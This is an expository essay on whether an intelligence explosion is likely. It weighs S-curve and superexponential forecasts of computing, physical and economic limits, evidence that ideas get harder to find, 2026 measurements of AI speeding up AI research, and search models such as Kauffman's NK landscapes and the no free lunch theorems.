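Modis estimated ceilings using Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential starts to look explosive. He did this even though he had rightly objected that an exponential has no knee, because its apparent position depends on the scale of the graph. He picked knees for population, oil and Moore's law, found them at 3% to 28% of the ceiling, and concluded that any trend at its knee had less than a hundredfold growth left. This implied that the fastest computers would never reach 10²⁵ operations per second. The rule is circular for Moore's law, because he had to assume the ceiling to calculate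 the percentage.

His forecasts have mostly done badly. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population and would stop for a while at 33% outside America and Europe. It is now above 90% in the United States and about three-quarters worldwide. He also expected American economic growth to slow steadily from 2013, but it has not.

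Even Modis's best example, the curve for American oil production, failed. Production had been falling since 1970, but fracking revived it, and since 2018 it has been above its old peak. The first S-curve was real, and a new technology started another one, as Kurzweil's theory would suggest. Modis knew that S-curves follow one another, but he argued that a series of them has an S-shaped envelope that levels off too. This must be true eventually, but it doesn't help predict when growth will level off unless someone can tell where on the envelope we are.

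*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) concludes that S-curves can describe short stretches of technological data but not long-term trends. Its example is optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips. The technology's performance once appeared to flatten but then kept improving.

### Measuring the trends at Santa Fe

Doyne Farmer, who had forecast artificial life in 1990, later worked on technology trends at the Santa Fe Institute. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether progress in computing had been exponential. The six measures were how much information devices could store, transmit and process, and what each of these cost. Five of the six data series began in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-breaking devices and fitted a family of curves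 that could grow slower than an exponential, at the same rate, or faster.

All six measures had grown faster than exponentially, which supports Kurzweil's reading of the past. The data end before 2006 and show no sign of the slowdown Modis predicted.

The 2011 study could not establish which kind of faster growth had occurred. In its main family of curves, the doubling time falls linearly to zero at a definite date, a finite-time singularity. A double exponential fitted about as well, and so did two ordinary exponentials with a break between them. These curves stay close together over the period with data but diverge sharply afterward.

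Kurzweil's own figures are too few to distinguish between very different forecasts. In a statement of his law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that computing speed doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about every year at the time of writing. If the doubling time kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero around 2050, and computing speed would become infinite. On his double exponential, the doubling time in 2050 would still be eight months.

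Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, then compared six proposed laws of technological progress on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. The records of cost and production covered between 10 and 39 years. Two of the laws matter most here:

- *Moore's law*, in a generalised form, holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year.
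- *Wright's law*, or the experience curve, holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936.

The researchers fitted each law to the data available at some point in the past, then checked its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's did almost as well. The economist William Nordhaus's combination of the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

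Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) while total production grows as e^(gt), cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. The two laws' predictions differ when the growth rate of production changes. If a technology's cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every three years, the cost halves in about nine years. If production starts to double every eighteen months, Wright's law predicts that the cost will halve in under five years, while Moore's law still predicts about nine.

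Wright's law also describes a feedback loop, since a lower price lets people buy more, and producing more lowers the price. This loop is usually too weak to run away on its own. If buyers spend a fixed amount each year and unit cost is proportional to total production x raised to the power −w, then dx/dt is proportional to x^w. Total production then reaches infinity in a finite time only if w is above 1, meaning that each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by more than half. With a 20% cut, w is about 0.32, and the percentage growth rate falls over time unless people keep spending more.

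The forecasts were useful, but their errors grew quickly. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error is a factor of two after eleven years and about five after twenty-one. If it keeps growing in the same way, it reaches a factor of roughly fifty by 2045. Nagy and colleagues also noted that large plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the actual world average for such plants at nearly 6 cents, within the range.

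MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, accepted these results. Its *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* cites the 2013 study as evidence that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common. But this makes computing less special than Kurzweil suggested, since beer has also become cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, though much more slowly.

### How far away the physical limits are

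Exponential growth has to stop eventually. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose population can double every 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in under two days.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in *Nature* in August 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The same computer could store about 10³¹ bits.

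To reach this limit, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimated about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He ended the article by calculating that computers would take 250 years to reach the higher limit if Moore's law held, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long. Clark (2000) quoted this ending on the Extropians' list four days after the article appeared.

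Kurzweil's curve would reach physical limits much sooner. If a $1,000 computer weighs about a kilogram, the curve reaches 10⁴⁰ operations per second in 2075 and passes Lloyd's absolute limit around 2090. Yet Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century. His double exponential must therefore break down earlier than he allowed.

The heat released by computing sets a nearer limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each low-precision operation. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, chips could become more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

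Faster growth could also come from using more matter and energy instead of using them better. The computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out that this has a limit too. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and the matter in it probably grows more slowly because space is mostly empty. Under cubic growth, the yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since expansion began. The rate falls to 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years, so any steady exponential eventually overtakes cubic growth.

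Szabo's limit matters only after people have used up nearby resources. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so that use could double 44 times before anyone has to go to another star.

Like Benford's resistive term, these limits rule out infinite growth but not an intelligence explosion, because the human brain is far below them. Nearly 80 doublings separate Kurzweil's figure for the brain from Lloyd's for ordinary matter. The first 20 could make a machine a million times as fast as a brain. Szabo expected practical obstacles to matter long before the ultimate limits did.

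### Computing, spending and memory in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was close. He expected them to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and they passed it in 2013.

His forecast for ordinary buyers was less accurate. He had predicted that $1,000 in 2001 dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. After inflation, that was about the price of an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a thirtieth of his prediction, and less than a hundredth of it on ordinary 32-bit numbers. The card's successor, released in January 2025, was about a quarter faster at both but also cost a quarter more, so speed per dollar improved only for programs that could use even less precise numbers.

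The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is a 1,600-fold increase in five years, or a doubling about every six months. Epoch AI estimates that the speed per dollar of AI chips improves by roughly 30% a year, which accounts for only about a fourfold increase over the same period. The remaining factor of roughly 400 came mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

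Kurzweil was therefore right that spending would rise and speed up the growth of computing. But his model also predicted that higher spending would make the amount of computing each dollar buys grow ever faster, and this has not happened. Wright's law also implies that prices should fall faster when production booms. The evidence against Wright's law is weak, however, because prices during a shortage include large profits and can stay high while manufacturing costs fall.

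Modis predicted that computing power would fall far short of Kurzweil's numbers, mainly because people would stop wanting more of it, just as they had stopped asking for faster cars. So far, demand has grown instead. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

Demand has even exceeded the supply of memory chips. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. Such a shortage does not mean that memory technology has reached its limit. The price of solar power also rose for a few years before 2010, partly because materials were scarce, and then began falling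 again.

Money is a much closer limit than physics. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would exceed today's world output by 2035. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, the growth of computing will depend much more on how quickly chips improve, unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

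## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

AI progress depends on new ideas as well as on chips and money, and researchers usually find the easiest ideas first. Several people who studied complex societies and the history of invention therefore thought progress would slow. They were mostly right that each advance makes the next one harder, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if researchers' ability rises faster than the difficulty.

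### The returns condition

Let A be the ability of AI systems and S the amount of research effort that goes into improving them. An equation that economists use for the growth of technology gives

A'/A = k·S^λ·A^(−β)

A'/A is the growth rate of ability, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same effort improves ability by a smaller percentage as A rises.

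As long as people do the research, S depends on how many researchers a society trains and pays. If AI does the research, S grows with A. The simplest assumption is that the two are proportional, because when a program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it as researchers. Then, with a new constant c,

A'/A = c·A^(λ−β)

This is the equation for a finite-time singularity, with δ = λ − β. A becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β and grows exponentially if they are equal. If λ is smaller, the growth rate keeps falling, although A still rises without limit. In the table, λ = 1 and the initial growth rate is 10% a year.

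| A has grown | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 5.9 years | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 4 times | 10 years | 14 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | 14 years | 23 years | 90 years |
| 100 times | 18 years | 46 years | 990 years |
| without limit | 20 years | never | never |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. That factor is 1.4 in the first column, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The threshold is therefore the same as in Yudkowsky's series of computer doublings, which adds up to a finite time only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

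The result also depends on S being proportional to A. AI researchers have to run experiments, which need chips. Suppose that effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers and on a fixed stock of chips, so that S is proportional to the square root of A. An explosion then requires λ/2 to be greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, growth is only exponential, even though ideas are no harder to find than before.

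### Tainter's declining returns

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made the broadest case for diminishing returns in his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. He later edited a volume on the prehistoric American Southwest for the Santa Fe Institute's book series.

1. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules.
2. Complexity is expensive, because other people have to feed and pay everyone involved.
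3. Societies tend to use the cheapest and most effective solutions first.
4. Each further addition therefore brings less benefit for its cost.
5. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has little left for a new crisis, and it may collapse into something simpler.

Rome was one of his main examples. Its early conquests paid for themselves, since the treasure of one defeated kingdom helped finance the next campaign. This feedback loop ended when Rome ran out of rich neighbours it could cheaply defeat. Later emperors had to defend long borders out of annual taxes. They covered emergencies by putting less silver in the coinage, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to a few per cent silver by about AD 270. A larger army and civil service then cost far more than the earlier ones but only preserved what the empire already had.

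Tainter thought modern research was following the same course. In one calculation, he divided American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and the result fell by more than half between 1930 and 1982. This measure exaggerates the problem because health spending roughly tripled as a share of income, and life expectancy could not have tripled too, however much medical knowledge improved.

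His argument is about human societies. It supports a β above zero but does not establish that β is greater than λ, because a society that adds officials does not become better at inventing the next reform. He also allowed that a new source of energy could sustain further complexity for a time, as coal and oil had done. Cheap machine researchers might do something similar for science.

### Patents per inventor

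Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation*, tested the idea on American patents. José Lobo had worked with Geoffrey West on the 2007 study of cities. Between 1974 and 2005, the average team behind a patent grew by nearly half, and patents per inventor fell by roughly a fifth. Utah State University's account of the research mentions a database of three million patents and quotes Tainter, who became a professor there, as warning that innovation was "heading in the direction of becoming either unproductive or unaffordable".

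A fall of a fifth in patents per inventor over 31 years is less than 1% a year, which is slow for so strong a warning. It also allows a rough estimate of β. The US patent office had issued about 3.8 million numbered patents by 1974 and 6.9 million by 2005, so the total grew 1.8 times. If A is the total number of patents and λ is 1, a constant number of patents per inventor would give a β of 1. The actual decline gives a β of about 1.4, which implies slowing growth but is not far from the threshold.

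Patents are a poor measure of ability, however. A patent for a minor change to a bottle cap counts as much as one for the transistor, and an inventor does not become twice as capable when the number of patents doubles. Teams may also have grown because email made it easier to work together.

The trend reverses with a different denominator. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that followed all patenting by American firms over 45 years. The study found that patents per unit of research input rose on average, with no systematic long-run decline after accounting for inputs. This directly challenges the 2010 result, although firms may also have learned to file more patents on smaller ideas.

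Strumsky and Lobo later contributed to a more hopeful finding. They worked with Hyejin Youn and Luis Bettencourt at the Santa Fe Institute on a study of patents as combinations of existing technologies, which Klein (2015) describes in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*. Inventors were introducing entirely new technologies much more slowly than before, but they kept finding new combinations at a steady rate. Possible combinations are plentiful because doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred can form 19,900. Most combinations are useless, though, and someone still has to find the good ones. In models of search such as Kauffman's NK model, good combinations become rarer as designs improve.

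### Huebner's falling rate of innovation

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in California, claimed in 2005 that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He used a published history to count about 7,200 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages, then divided the yearly number by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to seven events a year per billion people, which Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) compares to the rate in 1600.

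World population was nearly twelve times larger in 2005 than in 1600, so the same rate per person meant nearly twelve times as many events. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but argued that the increase had not kept up with population growth. But most people have never had the chance to do research, so world population is a crude measure of research effort.

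Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list of events as arbitrary. Drexler thought it would be better to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing. In Huebner's defence, the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 comparison by the researcher Michael Woodley, which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and one drawn from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This suggests that the choice of events was not merely personal taste. But historians may all underrate recent work in the same way, since its importance often takes decades to become clear. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls Huebner "as kooky as Kurzweil" without explaining what is wrong with his data.

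Huebner's second measure, American patents per head, has not held up. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005), it peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985 and had recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. In 2019 Americans received about 167,000 patents, more per head than in 1915. Changes in patent law make any comparison over a century doubtful, but they weaken the evidence for Huebner's original decline as much as the evidence for the later rise. Huebner also told *New Scientist* that innovation would sink to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024, which did not happen.

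### Hanson's harder tasks

Tainter and Huebner were writing about civilisation as a whole. Hanson applied the same idea to Vinge's Singularity in his opening comment for the 1998 discussion. He described a common picture in which an engineer works on making itself 1% smarter, and each further 1% takes the same amount of work. If the first improvement takes a month, the second takes slightly less, and the total is

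1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

The engineer's intelligence would become infinite in less than nine years. As with Yudkowsky's doublings, this would not happen if the work grew as fast as the designer's ability, which here means each improvement taking only 1% more work than the last.

Hanson thought experience supported the view that each improvement makes the next one harder. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly when they start a job and then more slowly. IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks got harder too. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later made a related argument about brain science and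 called the effect a "complexity brake".

These examples are good evidence that difficulty rises. The students and factory workers are weaker evidence about runaway improvement, because they can't redesign the brains they learn with. Moore's law is more relevant, but interpreting it requires knowing how much research effort had grown and how much the engineers' tools had added to that effort.

Hanson also argued that an increase in intelligence or speed raises the economy's output once but need not make it grow faster afterwards. In the returns equation, a single increase in S raises the growth rate, but only temporarily if β is above zero. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once and then contributes nothing more. Growth returns to its old rate after ability has quadrupled if β = 0.5, or after it has risen by about 40% if β = 2.

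### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in his posts of late 2008 and again in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" in 2013. One reply drew on human evolution. Natural selection did not become more effective while it was producing the human brain, so if each gain in intelligence had made the next one much harder, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But apes that used simple tools evolved into people who could build cities in only a few million years, and their brains only about tripled in size.

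In the equation, if research effort is constant, ability A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β). With β = 0.5, it grows with the square of time, and with β = 2, it grows with the square root. When λ is 1, feeding ability back into research therefore causes an explosion only if progress was already accelerating without the feedback.

The growth of human ancestors' brains, as measured from fossil skulls, passes this test if brain size is a proxy for ability. Very roughly, their brains measured 450 cm³ three million years ago, 650 cm³ two million years ago and 950 cm³ one million years ago, compared with about 1,350 cm³ today. This increase of about 40% every million years is exponential, which implies a β close to zero.

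But brain volume is a poor measure of how well a brain works, and it has not increased for at least the last hundred thousand years. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger, because intelligence probably helped people more once they had tools, language and clever rivals. In that case S was rising, and β could be higher than the skulls suggest. Yudkowsky's example makes a very steep rise in difficulty unlikely, but it cannot show whether β is slightly below or slightly above 1.

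His other reply was that researchers' brains stayed the same throughout past curves, including Moore's law, so those curves do not show what would happen if the designers improved too. This is a fair answer to Hanson's example. Moore's law also does not simply show progress under constant effort, because the industry kept hiring more engineers.

### Chips and the whole economy

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the study that the 1998 debate had lacked. They compared growth with research effort in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. Their best-known result is that the progress produced by each unit of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry kept spending more. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this result to argue against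 an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. He adds that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar brought about half as much growth. Drug regulators also began to demand much more testing, so harder ideas are not the only cause of the decline in new drugs per dollar.

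He concludes that AI is unlikely to be an exception, and gives Moore's law as evidence. But an eighteenfold drop is small compared with what the industry achieved over the same period. When growth is steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so

β/λ = growth rate of effort / growth rate of A

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives β/λ = 0.2, far below the threshold of 1, so each doubling took only 15% more effort than the last. If chips had done this research themselves, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research, progress would have exploded.

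That second assumption fails for ordinary chips, so the figure does not show that an explosion was ever possible, but it does show that one is compatible with a large fall in research productivity. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found a much steeper rise in difficulty. Productivity grew by less than 2% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year, which gives a β of about 3 if λ is 1. Tainter's pessimism therefore fits the economy well but chips badly. The prospect of an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research is more like chips or more like the economy as a whole.

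### Estimates for AI research

The same method gives an estimate for AI software. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given language-model performance by a factor of nearly three each year. λ/β would be about 1.6 if research effort doubled each year, which would allow runaway improvement, but about 0.8 if effort quadrupled, which would not. Both figures are plausible, because effort could be measured by the number of researchers, which has grown fairly quickly, or by their experiments, which have grown faster still.

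Published estimates are just as uncertain. In a 2025 model of a software-driven explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 for λ/β and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. An earlier study by Ege Erdil and two colleagues estimated the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. The ratio also may not stay constant. β must rise as AI software approaches the best possible efficiency, so any explosion would eventually slow down.

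All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Since 2026, researchers have had some direct evidence of what happens when AI does part of it. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

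METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

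A faster pace means that effort is currently growing quickly enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. An explosion and a single improvement in research tools would both look like this at first, so it will be important to see whether the pace keeps rising after growth in human staff and computing power slows.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers individual tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates for research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help.

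| Task | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs finished models | – | 25%, August to October |

Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. However, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

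The difference between kinds of task also limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a project is half monitoring and half writing such code, the tasks agents complete take no human time, and people do the rest at their old speed. People then have 48% of the original work left, so the project goes about twice as fast. Even if agents did all the monitoring, the project would go only 2.7 times as fast, because people would still have to do three-quarters of the coding.

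OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents already supply a substantial share of research effort.

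### Forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

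They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. An exponential projection of how much employees said AI was helping them gave mid-2028. Their own model, which includes the feedback from automated research, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The forecast of very capable AI researchers in the next year or two therefore does not depend entirely on strong feedback, although the expectation of a rapid explosion afterwards does.

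There are reasons to be cautious. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The new evidence suggested faster progress than expected, but it also meant that the model had been badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why. They also relied more on METR's estimate than on any other evidence, so an error in it would affect most of their methods.

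Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind at about the same time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argued that automated AI research would compress so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. On 27 November he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures forecast. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

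Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one was high enough to require a plan. Their forecasts for 2027 differed more clearly. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, whereas Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

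## Limits on search in rugged landscapes and the no free lunch theorems

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it does not explain why they do. Researchers at and around the Santa Fe Institute offered mathematical explanations by treating invention as a search through an enormous set of possible designs and working out how much a searcher can expect to find. Most of them were studying genes, factories or search programs, and other people later used their results to argue about self-improving AI.

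### Kauffman's NK model

Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model in the late 1980s to study how interactions between genes affect evolution. It generates a *fitness landscape*, in which the height of each possible design is its quality, and two designs are neighbours if they differ by one change. N is the number of parts in a design. Each part can be set to 0 or 1, so there are 2ᴺ designs. K is the number of other parts that affect how much each part contributes. For each part, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of its own setting and the settings of the K parts that affect it. This number is the part's contribution, and the quality of a design is the average of its parts' contributions.

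Suppose three parts are arranged in a ring (N = 3), and each part's contribution depends on its own setting and the next part's (K = 1). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that all three happened to draw the same numbers.

| Own setting | Next part's setting | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The designs then score as follows.

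| Design | Contributions | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 (also 010 and 001) | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 110 (also 011 and 101) | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 111 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |

A climber that starts at 100 and always takes the best available step moves to 000. It then gets stuck, because all three neighbours of 000 score only 0.3. If it had accepted the smaller improvement to 110, one more step would have taken it to 111, the best design. To get from 000 to 111, it has to pass through worse designs or change all three parts at once.

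With K = 0, each part has a best setting that doesn't depend on the others, so hill climbing always finds the best design, after N/2 steps on average. Changing one part when K = N − 1 redraws every part's contribution to the design's quality, so the quality of one design can't be used to predict that of its neighbours.

On such a fully random landscape, improvements quickly become rare. Suppose the climber starts at a design of average quality, where half the neighbours are better, and moves to one of these at random. On average, the new design ranks halfway up the better ones, so about a quarter of its own neighbours are better still. After the next step, about an eighth are. The climber therefore needs about 2 tries to find its first improvement, 4 to find its second and 1,024 to find its tenth, unless it first reaches a design with no better neighbours.

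It usually doesn't. Altenberg's *NK Fitness Landscapes* (1997) gives formulas for the number of peaks, the length of a climb and the quality of a typical peak. For K = N − 1, the formulas produce these figures.

| Parts | Peaks | Steps in a climb | Quality of a typical peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 93 | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10²⁸ | 4.6 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁹⁸ | 6.9 | 0.53 |

Kauffman called the decline in the last column the "complexity catastrophe". The best possible design still scores about 0.8 in each case, but a climber on a large landscape has almost no chance of finding it.

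Most real designs fall between the two extremes. When K is small, the highest peaks share many settings, so a climber that reaches one good design is probably near others. Climbers can also make larger jumps. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes climbers that weigh the size of an improvement against the number of changes it needs, which lets them jump over valleys.

### Technology as search

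In *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000) applied a version of the model to firms. A firm makes its product by a "recipe" of many operations, and a new recipe costs more to test the more operations it changes. They wanted to know how far from its current recipe a firm should look.

Their patent application, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2004), includes simulations of recipes with 100 operations. If each operation depended on one other and the current recipe was average, the firm did best by changing about 50 operations at once. If each depended on five others, it did best by changing about 5. A firm with a very good recipe did best by staying close to it, since a distant recipe was likely to be average. Returns to search therefore diminish even when the firm searches as well as it can.

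McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2011, calculated how fast such a search lowers costs. In their model, an inventor repeats three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the d − 1 other components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

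After many attempts t, the cost c falls as

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and components don't interact, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total. If each change affects three components, it takes 8 times as many, and if it affects ten, 1,024 times. A γd of 3 means that each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for Wright's law. If components differ in how many others they affect, the slowest to improve eventually holds back the whole technology, and long periods without progress may end in sudden large gains.

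McNerney and colleagues were interested in products such as solar panels, but their result has a direct bearing on self-improving software. Let c be the cost of running a program and A = 1/c the number of copies that a fixed stock of chips can run. If S is the number of attempts per year, the model becomes

A'/A = k·S·A^(−γd)

This is the returns equation from the discussion of research productivity, with λ = 1 and β = γd. If the copies do the research, so that S grows with A, a runaway happens only if γd is below 1. With γ = 1, blind trial and error can't produce one. A program whose parts don't interact would improve exponentially, and any interaction would make its growth rate fall.

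But the inventor in this model learns nothing from earlier attempts, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledged that an intelligent designer should do better. Forethought's central estimate for AI software is a λ/β of about 1.2, which corresponds to a γd of about 0.8. Blind search at γ = 1 could not reach a value that low even without interactions, so the estimate is consistent with researchers choosing their experiments sensibly, though it is very uncertain.

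### No free lunch

A better search method might seem to be the way out. Two researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, David Wolpert and William Macready, studied whether any method is better than the others on every kind of problem. Wolpert and Macready (1995), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, proved that none is. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(c | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(c | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to every possible solution, m is the number of different solutions tried, and c is the set of values found. The sum runs over all possible problems. Across all of them, every search method finds equally good solutions on average in the same number of tries.

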